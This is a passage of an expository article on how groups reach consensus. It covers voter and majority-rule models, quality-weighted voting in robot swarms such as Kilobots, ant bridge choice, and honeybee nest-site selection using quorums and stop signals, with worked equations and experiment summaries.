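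The number of games needed for everyone to agree on one word also grows as N^1.5, so each agent plays on the order of √N games. The agreement comes suddenly, and the final transition takes up a smaller share of the process in larger groups. Going from 100 to 10,000 agents makes the whole process about 1,000 times longer but the final transition only about 320 times longer. The group is certain to agree eventually, because there is always some chance that one agent will speak to every other agent twice, using the same word each time. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used language models as the hearers in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*.

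### The four rules compared

The table compares the rules in a well-mixed group of N agents. Times are in updates or meetings per agent. The figures for 10,000 agents assume that the group starts evenly split or, in the naming game, that every agent starts with an empty list.

| Rule | What an agent remembers | Time to agreement | Time for 10,000 agents | Chance that the initial majority wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
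| Voter model | Its opinion | Proportional to N | About 6,900 | Equal to its starting share |
| Majority rule, groups of three | Its opinion | ln N to 2 ln N | About 18 | Close to 1 if its lead is well above √N |
| Three-state rule | Its opinion, or that it has none | Of order log N | About 28 | Close to 1 if its lead is well above √N log N |
| Naming game | A list of words, of order √N at the peak | Of order √N | Of order 100 | There is no initial majority |

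The voter model's neutrality can be useful, even though the model looks like the worst choice. If the initial opinions are just guesses, there is no reason to protect the majority. Valentini describes both the voter model and majority rule as popular decision rules for robot swarms. The swarms combine these rules with longer advertising of better options, as the Kilobots did.

### Do people behave like this?

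Like DeGroot's rule, the basic voter model is unrealistic as a description of society because it always ends in unanimity. Redner describes the more realistic versions as instructive theoretical games, because nobody had calibrated them with social data. The review *Opinion dynamics* argues that researchers need to estimate a model's parameters from evidence and check its predictions, as well as show that a few simple rules can produce a pattern.

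*Is the Voter Model a model for voters?* (Fernández-Gracia, Suchecki and colleagues, 2013) compared a version of the voter model with US presidential elections from 1980 to 2012. In the simulation, people copied others in their home county half of the time and others in the county where they worked the other half, sometimes wrongly. The numbers of residents and commuters came from the census. In the real elections, the standard deviation of a party's vote share across counties stayed at about 11 percentage points, and the similarity between counties fell with the logarithm of the distance between them.

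The researchers adjusted the amount of copying error until the simulated spread matched the real one. The model then reproduced the effect of distance, which they had not adjusted it to match. They also ran it from the 2000 results forward to 2004. For 80 per cent of counties, the predicted deviation from the national average was between 0.6 and 1.5 times the real one.

This is good evidence that the model captures how votes vary from place to place, but weaker evidence that copying is the cause. The error term covers everything else that changes votes, including the media and people's own judgement. Counties also tend to vote much as they did four years earlier, so a fair test would compare the model with a forecast that repeats the 2000 results. The model does not predict which party wins and was not designed to.

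Some versions of the model include loyal voters. *Mean Field Voter Model of Election to the House of Representatives* (2017), a study of Japanese elections, argues that it is too simple to assume everyone's opinion can change through contact with others. In its version, each party has fixed supporters, and only the floating voters copy others.

Vendeville (2025), in *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations*, tested the model on individual Twitter accounts from the 2017 French presidential campaign. One account's influence on another was weighted by the share of the second account's retweets that were of the first account's posts. Vendeville fixed the opinions of parties and other political organisations, then calculated which party each remaining user would favour most often in the long run. The predicted party matched the one the user openly supported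 in 92.5 per cent of cases.

Much of this success comes from the data. People mostly retweet their own side, so counting a user's retweets of political organisations gives the right party for 95.1 per cent of the users who made any, against 96.2 per cent for the model. The model's main advantage is that it also covers the 27 per cent of users who made none. When Vendeville used mentions instead of retweets, the model identified only 2 per cent of the supporters of the far-right Front National, probably because people often mention opponents to attack them. The calculation describes a long-run balance, so it does not test whether anyone changed their mind by copying.

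Predicting how opinions change over time is a harder test. *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models* (2026) calibrated several models on the first years of real opinion data and then used them to predict later years. The models performed well on simulated data but failed on the real data. Calibration had caused most of them to "freeze", so their forecast for each year simply repeated the year before.

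## How does a group pick the best option and not just any option?

Copying and majority rules bring a group to a single choice regardless of how good that choice is. To solve the best-of-n problem, a swarm has to let an option's quality affect how opinions spread.

### The formal problem

As before, a swarm of N robots has decided when at least (1 − δ)N of them favour the same one of the n options. Each option also has a quality ρ, above 0 and at most 1, and a cost. *The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms* defines quality as whatever the designer programs the robots to measure and prefer, such as the size or brightness of a site, and cost as the average time a robot needs to obtain one measurement of that quality. The robots do not measure the cost, but it can still affect the outcome, because a robot on a long journey is not sharing its opinion. Energy use and danger count as costs only if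 they change this time. Otherwise the designer has to include them in the quality.

The problem has five variants, depending on whether the options differ in quality, in cost or in both.

| What differs | Example | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a tie) | Robots gather under one of two identical shelters | Either shelter |
| Cost only | Ants reach the same food by a short or a long bridge | The short bridge |
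| Quality only | Robots choose between two sites of equal size and distance, one of them brighter | The brighter site |
| Both, and they agree | Robots that prefer nearby food choose between a near and a far patch, and also find the near one sooner | The near patch |
| Both, and they conflict | Robots choose between poor food nearby and good food far away | Depends on how the designer weighs quality against time |

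When quality and cost conflict, the designer must define "best" by deciding how much extra quality is worth a longer journey. The survey had found only two robot studies of this variant by 2017. In one, the example in the table, the robots used cross-inhibition. In the other, robots had to gather under the smallest shelter that could hold them all, although they came across the larger one more easily.

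### Ants on two bridges

The standard example of a decision based on travel time alone is the double-bridge experiment in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron and Deneubourg, 1989). A bridge with two branches connects a nest to a food source. Ants leave pheromone as they walk, a scent that attracts other ants to the same path.

Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues (1997) explain that if the branches are equally long, the first ants choose at random. By chance a few more take one branch, their extra scent draws more ants to it, and the small lead grows. If one branch is shorter, the ants that happened to take it return first, having marked it in both directions. Suppose two ants leave the nest together, one on each branch, and crossing takes one minute on the short branch and two on the long one. After two minutes the first ant is back at the nest and has marked its branch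 twice, while the second has just reached the food and has marked its branch once. The next ants to leave therefore find more scent on the short branch, although no ant has measured or compared the two.

If experimenters add the shorter branch later, the colony does not switch to it, because the old branch already carries too much scent. The black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, can find the shorter branch another way. An ant halfway along the long branch often notices that it is heading almost at right angles to the direction it needs, and turns back. In this species the colony's choice therefore depends partly on each ant's memory of direction.

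Robots can find the faster of two paths without scent trails. In *Majority-rule opinion dynamics with differential latency* (2011), Montes de Oca, Ferrante and colleagues studied robots that must work in teams of three to carry objects between two places. Each team takes the path that most of its members prefer, then returns, and the robots form new teams. No robot knows how long either path takes.

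The majority rule is essential here. Suppose that half the robots favour each path and that the short one takes half as long. Supporters of the short path come back twice as often, so they make up two thirds of the robots available for new teams. If every team followed a random member, two thirds of the departing robots would take the short path, and the swarm would stay evenly split. Under majority rule, a team of three takes the short path with probability 20/27 (74 per cent), so support for it grows. The swarm can still settle on the long path if too few robots favour the short one at the start.

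### Explore, estimate, advertise, update

Journey time can't help if the sites are equally far away, so robots then have to measure quality themselves and pass on the result. Valentini describes a cycle that works for all five variants:

1. The robot explores the option it currently favours and takes one measurement of its quality.
2. It returns to a shared area and advertises its opinion to nearby robots. The average length of this period is ρg, where ρ is the measured quality and g is a time that the designer sets.
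3. Just before it leaves, it looks at its neighbours' latest opinions and applies a decision rule, such as copying one of them or following the majority.
4. It explores the option it now favours, even if this is the same one as before.

With the parameter g set to 8.4 minutes, a robot advertises a site of quality 1 for 8.4 minutes on average and a site of quality 0.5 for 4.2 minutes. The extra advertising time is the better site's only advantage, since robots do not transmit a site's quality or compare two sites. A robot replaces its quality estimate each time it visits the site, which limits the damage from a bad measurement.

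### The weighted voter model

In *Self-Organized Collective Decision Making*, Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo (2014) combined this cycle with the voter model. In the resulting weighted voter model, when an agent finishes advertising, it copies the opinion of one random neighbour that is still advertising.

Suppose there are two options, A and B, and a share x of a very large, well-mixed group favours A. If exploring takes much longer than advertising, all agents complete a cycle in about the same time, which can serve as the unit of time. The number of agents advertising A at any moment is proportional to ρ_A x, and the number advertising B to ρ_B(1 − x). The share of advertisers who favour A is therefore

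p = ρ_A x / (ρ_A x + ρ_B(1 − x)).

An agent that updates adopts A with probability p. Per unit of time, the group gains supporters of A at rate p and loses them at rate x, so dx/dt = p − x, which simplifies to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(ρ_A − ρ_B) / (ρ_A x + ρ_B(1 − x)).

If A is better than B, every factor is positive as long as both options have supporters, so in a very large group, support for the better option always grows, however small it is at the start. If the options are equally good, dx/dt is zero and the model is the ordinary voter model.

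If option A has quality 1, option B has quality 0.9 and the agents are evenly split, p is 0.5/0.95, so 52.6 per cent of the agents that update choose A. If all agents updated together, each round would multiply the ratio of A supporters to B supporters by 1/0.9, and A would pass 90 per cent after 21 rounds. If A were twice as good as B, it would pass 90 per cent after four rounds.

If advertising takes up most of the cycle, the better option's supporters make up about the same share of the advertisers as of the group. The better option still wins because its supporters advertise for longer and so reconsider less often.

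In a finite group, chance matters too. Let W_A and W_B be the numbers of agents advertising A and B. Supporters of A stop advertising at a total rate of W_A/(ρ_A g), and each then copies a B with probability W_B/(W_A + W_B). Supporters of B switch to A at a rate given by the same expression with A and B exchanged. Dividing one rate by the other leaves ρ_A/ρ_B. At every moment, A is therefore ρ_A/ρ_B times as likely to gain a supporter as to lose one. This is a random walk with a constant bias, and if A starts with m supporters out of N, its chance of winning is

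(1 − (ρ_B/ρ_A)^m) / (1 − (ρ_B/ρ_A)^N).

When two options have qualities of 1 and 0.9 and the agents start evenly split between them, a group of ten chooses the better option 63 per cent of the time and a group of 100 chooses it 99.5 per cent of the time. If only one agent in 100 favours the better option at the start, the group chooses it 10 per cent of the time. From the same start, that rises to 50 per cent if the better option is twice as good as the other.

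Exploration time does not appear in this formula, even if one site takes longer to explore than the other. Supporters of a distant site advertise less often, but they also reconsider less often, and the two effects cancel out, so a swarm that uses this rule decides on quality alone. This is useful if a distant site is worth the journey, but the swarm can't use the rule to find the shorter of two equally good paths.

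In a 2014 paper, Valentini and colleagues ran 25,000 simulations for each setting. With ten agents, the outcome depended mostly on how many initially favored each site, while larger swarms chose the better site much more reliably. The time to full agreement grew only with the logarithm of the swarm's size.

They also added random errors to the measurements of two sites with qualities of 1 and about 0.97. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, more than six times the difference between the sites, did not change the chance of a correct decision. Errors that are too high as often as too low average out over many visits, but an error that always favours the same site would not.

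### Majority rule weighted by quality

Suppose now that each agent listens to three random advertisers and adopts the majority opinion. The share choosing A is then 3p² − 2p³, and this rule no longer guarantees that the group picks the better option.

Let A be twice as good as B, with qualities of 1 and 0.5. Then p = 2x/(1 + x), or equivalently x = p/(2 − p). Support for A neither grows nor shrinks if

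3p² − 2p³ = p/(2 − p).

Dividing both sides by p and clearing the fraction gives 2p³ − 7p² + 6p − 1 = 0, which factors into (p − 1)(2p² − 5p + 1) = 0. The solution p = 1 is full agreement on A. The only other solution between 0 and 1 is p = (5 − √17)/4, or about 0.219, which corresponds to x ≈ 0.123. The better option therefore wins only if it starts with more than about 12 per cent of the group. A share of 10 per cent would next fall to 8.7 per cent, and a share of 15 per cent would rise to 16.9 per cent.

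The threshold rises as the options become more alike. It is 42 per cent when the qualities are 1 and 0.9, and 50 per cent when they are equal. It stays below one half whenever A is better, so a very large group that starts evenly split still chooses correctly. The group can choose wrongly if few agents favour the better option at first, for example because they found it late.

The threshold also depends on whether a robot counts its own opinion along with its neighbours', as it does in the version that Valentini and colleagues ran on robots. With two neighbours, a supporter of A switches only if both advertise B, with probability (1 − p)², and a supporter of B switches only if both advertise A, with probability p². These flows balance when x(1 − p)² = (1 − x)p², which gives x = 0.2, or 20 per cent, if A is twice as good. The threshold is higher than 12 per cent because a robot's own vote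 counts the same whatever the quality of its option. Both figures assume that advertising is brief. With the Kilobots' actual times for advertising and exploring, the threshold is about 26 per cent.

### The first experiments with Kilobots

The 2014 paper reported no robot experiments, and its simulated agents were points that could pass through one another. The first test with robots came a year later in *Efficient Decision-Making in a Self-Organizing Robot Swarm* (Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo, 2015), which used 100 Kilobots. This is the experiment with two sites and a lamp from the opening section. The arena was 190 centimetres long and 100 wide, with a nest in the middle and the two sites, of quality 1 and 0.5, at the ends. The team replaced copying with majority rule, which was faster, because the robots had limited battery life.

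Each robot gave itself a random identification number so that its neighbours would not count it twice. It collected opinions only in the last three seconds before leaving the nest, to avoid acting on old information. The advertising and exploring times varied at random around their averages. If all the robots had moved in step, those with the same opinion would probably have clustered together.

The experimenters tried two settings. A robot could count at most 5 opinions in one and 25 in the other, including its own.

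| Maximum number of opinions | Average number counted | Runs | Runs with a broad majority for the better site | Time to a 90 per cent majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 10 | 10 | About 70 minutes |
| 25 | 8.6 | 10 | 10 | About 60 minutes |

Valentini and colleagues' fuller 2016 report gives 95 per cent intervals of 66 to 80 minutes for the first setting and 55 to 69 minutes for the second. The robots were therefore faster when they counted more opinions, but the equations also predict that counting more opinions makes the swarm less accurate.

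Under the 2014 paper's definition, the problem is solved only if every agent favours the best option, and the Kilobots almost never reached full agreement on it. Under the large-majority definition with δ = 0.1, all 20 runs succeeded, though this is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent. The task was also easy, since the better site had twice the quality of the other and began with the support of half the robots, well above the threshold.

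Each robot made about seven trips in 90 minutes, while a robot that visited both sites and compared them would have needed only two. Valentini and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2015 paper, but reply that direct comparison is more sensitive to noisy measurements and becomes less efficient as the number of options grows. They also note that most honeybees in a swarm visit only one or two of the available sites. Both arguments are reasonable, but the experiment tested neither of them, because there were only two sites and the beacons broadcast the exact quality of each. The experiment showed that a hundred very simple robots can make a correct decision together, but not that this task needed that many.

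### Which colour is commoner?

In 2016 Valentini and co-workers introduced another task, collective perception, in which the options have no separate locations. Twenty small wheeled robots called e-pucks drove over a floor two metres square, with black and white tiles ten centimetres wide, and had to decide which colour covered more of it. A colour's quality is the share of the floor it covers, so the same cycle applies. A robot that favours black estimates how much of the floor is black and advertises black for a time proportional to that estimate.

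The task has since become a common benchmark for comparing methods. Experimenters can make it harder by bringing the proportions of the two colours closer together. It can't be used to test swarms that vote by gathering at the site they prefer, because both colours are everywhere.

Under the formula for the weighted voter model, accuracy falls quickly as the options get closer in quality. On a floor that is 55 per cent black, the qualities are 0.55 and 0.45, and twenty well-mixed robots that start evenly split and measure perfectly would choose correctly about 88 per cent of the time. On a floor that is 52 per cent black, they would choose correctly about 69 per cent of the time.

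Real sensors sometimes misread a tile. According to Chin, Khaluf and Pinciroli (2022), in *Minimalistic Collective Perception with Imperfect Sensors*, earlier work on this task assumed that the robots' sensors were perfect. In their method, each robot first corrects for its own error rate. If it reads both colours correctly with probability b and sees black a share s of the time, its estimate of the black share is

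(s + b − 1) / (2b − 1).

On a floor that is 55 per cent black, for example, a sensor that is right 75 per cent of the time reports black 52.5 per cent of the time, and the formula recovers the true proportion, 0.275/0.5 = 0.55. Without the correction, unreliable sensors make an uneven floor look closer to an even mix than it is.

Each robot then averages its estimate with its neighbours', giving more weight to those with greater confidence. In simulations with 100 robots, each had to identify which of ten bands, such as 50 to 60 per cent, contained the true share. Swarms whose sensors were right more than 67.5 per cent of the time agreed on the correct band within 1,000 rounds of communication, even in a sparsely connected network.

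The method requires robots to know how accurate their sensors are, and a damaged robot may not. These simulations also gave robots independent random readings instead of simulating driving. A real robot sees neighbouring tiles one after another, so its successive readings are less informative if the tiles form patches of one colour.

### Beyond two options

In what Chin and colleagues call a best-of-10 problem, the options lie in order along a scale, so robots can compromise between them. Success with ten bands is therefore weak evidence that robots could choose among ten separate places.

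Most studies of separate options have used only two. In 2017, *The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms* listed just one experiment with more than two, in a maze with seven paths, and one calculation for three options. The calculation was for a rule that lets a robot switch only after it meets k robots in a row that favour the same other option. According to the survey, some results for two options might not hold for more.

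In a maze, small robots travelled between two places along paths of 86 to 178 centimetres. *Do Ants Need to Estimate the Geometrical Properties of Trail Bifurcations* (Garnier, Combe and colleagues, 2013) reports that the robots had no program for detecting a fork or measuring its angles. They moved partly at random and avoided walls, yet at forks, much like Argentine ants, they were more likely to take the branch that turned least from their current direction. In a network with several forks, a path can therefore attract traffic because it is straight, not only because it is short. This effect is easy to miss with two symmetrical branches.

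Extra options also make copying less reliable, even if none of them is closer in quality to the best. Suppose 100 agents use the weighted voter model, and the best option has quality 1 while all the others have quality 0.9. With two options that start with 50 supporters each, the best one wins 99.5 per cent of the time. With ten options that start with ten supporters each, the nine worse options together have the same effect as a single option with 90 supporters, and the best option wins only about 65 per cent of the time.

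Valentini and colleagues argued in 2015 that majority rule applies unchanged to any number of options, but they tested it with two. If ten options have equal support, three randomly chosen agents all favour different options 72 per cent of the time. This produces a tie, and the Kilobots were programmed to keep their opinions in a tie, so most updates would change nothing at first.

The two-option experiments also left out the search for options. Every Kilobot started with an opinion and knew the direction to each site. A swarm in an unfamiliar place has to discover its options, and a good site may have only one supporter at first. By the formula above, one supporter among 100 prevails half the time if its site is twice as good as the rival, but only one time in ten if its site has quality 1 and the rival 0.9. The good site's chances improve if other agents keep finding it independently.

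## How do honeybees and ants choose a nest, and what breaks a tie?

A honeybee colony faces a best-of-n problem whenever it divides. In late spring or early summer the old queen and about half the workers leave the hive, gather in a cluster on a nearby branch, and stay there until they have chosen a cavity to live in. The cluster may hold 10,000 bees, but, according to Rangel and colleagues (2010), only about 5 per cent of a swarm search for sites. The others keep still, probably to save energy.

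In *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and Passino (2006) describe how the scouts reach a decision:

1. A scout that finds a suitable cavity inspects it, flies back and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster. It runs forward shaking its abdomen, circles back and starts again. The angle of the run indicates the direction of the site and its duration indicates the distance.
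2. Other scouts follow the dance, fly to the site and inspect it themselves. They dance for it only if they also find it good enough.
3. A scout visits its site repeatedly and dances after each visit, but less each time. In the end it stops dancing, and soon afterwards it stops visiting.
4. When enough scouts are at one site together, they return to the cluster and press against other bees while vibrating their wing muscles, which makes a high-pitched sound called piping. The other bees respond by warming up their flight muscles. This usually takes an hour or more, and then the whole swarm takes off.

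The quorum is the number of scouts needed in step 4. One swarm filmed in July 1997 danced for about 16 hours over three days. Its scouts reported 11 sites in the first half of that time, with no clear favourite. One site gradually gained support in the second half, and by the last few hours every dance was for it.

### How a better site gains support

Scouts returning from an excellent site often perform 100 or more dance circuits in their first dance, and scouts from a mediocre site perform about a dozen. Each later dance is about 15 circuits shorter than the one before, whatever the site. A bee that starts with 90 circuits therefore performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315, and one that starts with 30 performs 45. A threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference in the total number of circuits.

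Seeley, Visscher and Passino call this effect nearly exponential, but by their arithmetic it is closer to quadratic. A bee whose first dance has 15m circuits performs 15m(m + 1)/2 in total, so doubling the first dance multiplies the total by three to four. The Kilobots' advertising time, by comparison, was directly proportional to quality.

The fading also prevents stalemates between groups of persistent dancers. In the team's computer model, swarms whose scouts lost enthusiasm more slowly than real bees often reached a quorum at several sites at once. Swarms whose scouts lost it faster struggled to reach a quorum anywhere.

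Seeley and Buhrman (2001), in *Nest-site selection in honey bees*, tested how well swarms choose. They worked on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, which has few natural cavities because it is nearly treeless. Each swarm had about 7,500 workers and a caged queen. Earlier trials had shown that bees prefer a 40-litre box to a 15-litre one but accept the smaller box if nothing better is available. In the main experiment, each of five swarms could choose among four 15-litre boxes and one 40-litre box, all 250 metres away. The 40-litre box stood in a different position each time, and the people counting scouts at the boxes did not know which one it was.

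Four of the five swarms chose the 40-litre box. If swarms chose at random, at least four of five would pick it less than 1 per cent of the time. Five trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent. In two of the successful trials, scouts found the good box about four hours after a mediocre one, so finding a box first did not guarantee that the swarm would choose it. In the failed trial, the scouts that had visited the good box hardly danced, and the researchers could not explain why.

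Seeley and Buhrman also filmed dances for a large and a small box on two swarms. Dances averaged about 36 waggle runs for the large box and 14 for the small one. The bees danced for about twice as long for the large box and spent less time circling back between runs. The researchers swapped the boxes' sizes halfway through, so location cannot explain the difference. Individual dances varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 28 runs for the large box. A single dance is therefore an unreliable measure of a site's quality, and a swarm needs many of them.

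### The quorum at the new site

Dances on a swarm usually all point to one site before the swarm leaves, so biologists long thought that scouts waited for the dancers to agree. *Choosing a home* (Seeley and Visscher, 2003) compared this idea with the alternative that scouts respond to the number of bees at a site. Seeley and Visscher offered each of four swarms two nest boxes. They attached a dark hut with a glass window to each box so that an observer could count the bees inside as well as outside, and they recorded the piping with microphones in the cluster.

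Piping began only when at least 10 to 15 bees were at one of the boxes. It did not depend on agreement among the dancers. In one swarm, it started twice while the dances were almost evenly divided between the boxes. In another, nearly every dance was for the same box, yet piping started each time the number of bees there reached about 20 and stopped when it fell to about 10. Because scouts spend most of their time at the cluster, 15 bees at a site at one moment means that roughly 150 are visiting it.

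Because these observations show a close association but not a cause, Seeley and Visscher ran a second experiment. They gave each of four swarms two trials, one with a single good box and one with five identical boxes close together, which spread the scouts out. On average, the swarms took off 196 minutes after discovering the single box and 442 minutes after discovering the group of five. Dances for five adjacent boxes all point to the same place, so if scouts were waiting for the dancers to agree, the five boxes should not have delayed takeoff. The delay is strong evidence for a quorum, although it does not show the exact number needed.

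A quorum is quicker than unanimity, because a few bees that keep dancing for a poor site can't hold up everyone else. But a swarm can also reach a quorum too soon. One of the swarms in the 2003 study took off while many scouts were still visiting both boxes, although in the last 20 minutes the dancers had made 2,824 waggle runs for one box and 360 for the other. The researchers had released the queen to see what would happen. The flying bees divided around a building, the larger part moved about 40 metres and stopped, and the swarm had to regroup before its second attempt succeeded. The zoologist Martin Lindauer saw two split take-offs among 19 swarms in the 1950s, and one of those swarms lost its queen.

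### Rock ants: lead first, then carry

The rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis* uses a quorum differently. When its nest is damaged, a few workers look for a new one. A worker that finds a good site leads one nestmate there, called a tandem run, and the follower learns the way and can lead others. Ants start leading tandem runs sooner when a site is better, so the population grows faster there.

Pratt, Mallon and colleagues (2002), in *Quorum sensing, recruitment, and collective decision-making during colony emigration*, found that only about a third of the workers in an ant colony recruit nestmates to a new site. Once a quorum of about 9 to 17 ants is there, recruiters stop leading nestmates in tandem runs and start carrying the passive majority of the colony, which moves ants three times as fast. After the switch, occasional tandem runs lead recruiters back to the old nest.

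*Quorum sensing by encounter rates in the ant Temnothorax albipennis* (Pratt, 2005) showed that an ant detects a quorum by how often it bumps into nestmates at the site. According to *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality of a fluctuating resource*, this takes about two minutes. Ants adjust the quorum when a move is urgent, and *Colony size affects collective decision-making in the ant Temnothorax albipennis* reports that colonies adopted a lower quorum after experimenters split them in two.

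Like robots in the weighted voter model, most of these insects do not compare sites. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* argues that the colony's choices can arise if each ant merely accepts or rejects a site by its own standard. In Pratt and colleagues' model, the quorum prevents one mistaken ant from moving the colony, because fast carrying starts only after several others have also accepted the site.

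Some ants have more influence than others, however. *The influence of the few* reports that a stable "oligarchy" controls the flow of information during house-hunting. The colony can still count as leaderless, but if it lost these ants, it might choose less well than its size suggests.

### The stop signal

Dances that fade and a limited supply of scouts explain how a better site overtakes a worse one, but not how a swarm chooses between two equally good sites. A possible answer came from a signal biologists already knew from foraging, in which a bee butts its head against a dancer and emits a brief vibration of about 350 hertz. Bees do this, for example, after an attack at a feeding place, to discourage others from going there.

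Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, looked for stop signals in house-hunting swarms. In close-up recordings of 40 dancers, 23 received a total of 109 stop signals from 40 different bees. A sender usually followed the dancer for about three circuits before butting it. Dancers rarely stopped at once, but on average they stopped 36 seconds after the first signal.

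The researchers then gave each of two swarms a choice between two identical boxes on the island. They marked scouts at one box with pink paint and scouts at the other with yellow, followed the dancers with a microphone, and noted the colour of each bee that delivered a signal. The table shows how many signals the dancers received from each group.

| Phase | Signals from scouts of the other box | Signals from scouts of the same box |
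|---|---|---|
| Choosing a site | 213 | 24 |
| Preparing to leave | 185 | 210 |

While the swarms were choosing, about nine signals in ten came from supporters of the rival box, far more than the numbers of marked scouts would predict. After piping began, dancers for both boxes received signals in proportion to the scouts' numbers. The signals probably then help stop all recruitment, so that the scouts are present when the swarm leaves.

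Two further swarms had only one box. During the choice, 26 per cent of their dancers received signals, compared with 66 per cent when there were two boxes, as we would expect if scouts mostly silence rivals. Nobody knows how a scout recognises a rival, but it may read the location from the dance or smell the difference. The paint is an unlikely cue, because scouts in the earlier, unpainted swarms also received signals.

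### Why stop signals can break a tie

This is cross-inhibition: a committed agent that meets a contrary opinion becomes uncommitted first, and either side can then recruit it. Seeley and colleagues used mean-field equations to work out its effect. Let A and B be the shares of scouts committed to two equally good sites, and U = 1 − A − B the uncommitted share. Then

dA/dt = γU − αA + ρAU − σAB

dB/dt = γU − αB + ρBU − σAB.

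The four terms describe what scouts do:

- γU is independent discovery. Uncommitted scouts find the site and commit to it at rate γ.
- αA is abandonment. Scouts lose interest at rate α, as when their dancing fades.
- ρAU is recruitment by dancing. It depends on both A and U because a dancer has to meet an uncommitted scout. Here ρ is a rate, whereas in the previous section it stood for quality.
- σAB is the effect of stop signals, which require a meeting between supporters of different sites.

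Subtracting one equation from the other shows what happens to a lead:

d(A − B)/dt = (A − B)(ρU − α).

The stop signals cancel out here because they remove the same number of scouts from each camp. They affect the lead only by changing U, the uncommitted share of scouts. A lead grows if U is above α/ρ and shrinks if it is below.

In an exact tie, let both camps have a share x. The shares stay constant when

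γU + x(ρU − α) = σx².

Without stop signals, the right-hand side is zero. Since γU is positive, ρU − α must then be negative, so any chance lead dies away and the swarm stays deadlocked. Stop signals release scouts from both camps and so enlarge the uncommitted pool. At the tipping point U equals α/ρ, which leaves γU = σx² with x = (ρ − α)/(2ρ). The critical strength of the stop signal is therefore

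σ = 4αγρ / (ρ − α)²,

provided that ρ is greater than α. Below this value the tie is stable. Above it, the slightest lead grows, because the larger camp recruits more of the released scouts, much as the majority recruits undecided agents in the three-state rule. Which site wins is a matter of chance.

Seeley and colleagues compared this model with two others. In one, scouts directly persuade scouts committed to a rival site to switch. In the other, scouts give stop signals to any dancer, including those dancing for their own site. Both models produce a stable deadlock when the sites are equal. Indiscriminate stop signals don't break the deadlock because the larger group also silences more of its own dancers, which cancels its advantage in recruitment.

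### Waiting when both sites are poor

Breaking a tie quickly is useful only if the sites are worth having. Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, found that a swarm modelled with the same equations can hold out for something better. They assumed that scouts discover and recruit to a site of value v at rate v, and abandon it at rate 1/v, where v can be greater than 1. The critical strength of the stop signal is then 4v³/(v² − 1)², which falls as the sites improve.

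The table compares two poor sites with two good ones at the same stop-signal strength, σ = 2. The shares are the values at which the equations settle.

| Value of both sites | Critical σ | Result at σ = 2 | Final shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | Deadlock | 40.5 per cent for each site, 19 per cent uncommitted |
| 5 | 0.9 | One site wins | 84 per cent for one site, 12 per cent for the other, 4 per cent uncommitted |

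With the poor sites, nearly a fifth of the scouts stay free to look elsewhere. When Pais and colleagues simulated such a swarm and later added a better third site, the swarm chose it. If no better site turns up, the swarm still has to leave before it uses up the honey it carries. It could gradually increase its stop signals until σ passes the critical value, and it would then pick one of the poor sites at random.

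When the sites differ in value and inhibition (σ) is weak, the only stable state may be one that favours the better site. If σ is too high, a second stable state appears in which most scouts favour the worse site, and an early lead can then trap the swarm there. The smallest difference in value that guarantees the swarm will choose the better site grows roughly in proportion to the sites' average value, and it grows faster when inhibition is stronger. Psychologists call a relationship like this Weber's law. For example, a person who can just tell 100 grams from 105 needs a difference of about 10 grams at 200.

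### More than two sites

Real swarms consider a dozen sites or more, and the two-site result does not extend easily to that many. In *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees*, Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2016) showed that a swarm using Pais and colleagues' rates cannot break a tie among three or more equally good sites. They therefore let the strength of scouts' interactions (dancing and stop signals) vary separately from that of their individual behavior (discovery and abandonment). The ratio between the two, r, becomes the model's main control parameter.

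With three sites that each have a value of 5, the swarm stays deadlocked at r = 1. At r = 3 the deadlock is still stable, but it can end if one site gains a large enough lead by chance. At r = 10 the swarm always chooses one site.

The ratio that makes a choice certain rises with the square of the number of sites. For N equal sites that are all very good, their equations give a ratio of roughly 2(N − 1)(N − 2), which is 4 for three sites, 12 for four and 144 for ten. A lead among N equal camps grows only if the uncommitted pool is larger than N − 2 camps combined. With three sites the pool has to be larger than one camp, and with ten it has to be larger than eight combined, which takes an enormous amount of signalling.

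Frequent signalling is less helpful when one site is better than the rest, because with less signalling the swarm has only one stable outcome. Reina and colleagues suggest that bees could handle both situations by changing how much they signal during the decision. The number of very similar good sites around a swarm may also have influenced how much its scouts signal.

### Robots that follow the bees' rule

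Besides the robots that used cross-inhibition to choose a food patch, researchers have tested a simpler bee model without stop signals, which List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2009) developed to explain why swarms choose so reliably. March-Pons, Múgica and colleagues (2023), in *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a Kilobot swarm*, programmed it into up to 35 Kilobots in a circular arena. At each step, a robot that is not advertising starts to advertise site j with probability

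p = (1 − λ)π + λf,

where π is the chance of discovering site j alone, f is the share of robots already advertising it, and λ sets how much robots rely on one another. The robot then advertises for a time proportional to the site's quality. If π is 0.2, f is 0.4 and λ is 0.9, p is 0.02 + 0.36 = 0.38, so most of the probability comes from imitation.

In the original model, every bee can see all the others, but the Kilobots responded only to messages from within 7 centimetres. They could reach consensus, but its strength depended on their density and movement as well as on λ. Robots that are too sparse or move too little do not form a connected network, and information stays within small groups. This limits how far mean-field results such as the critical σ apply in practice, because they assume that any two scouts can meet.

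The rule would also have trouble breaking a tie between two sites that are equally good and equally easy to find. Its equations settle on the same share for both, however strongly the robots imitate one another. A small group may still drift toward one site by chance, but the rule would not keep it there.

### What live bees have and have not confirmed

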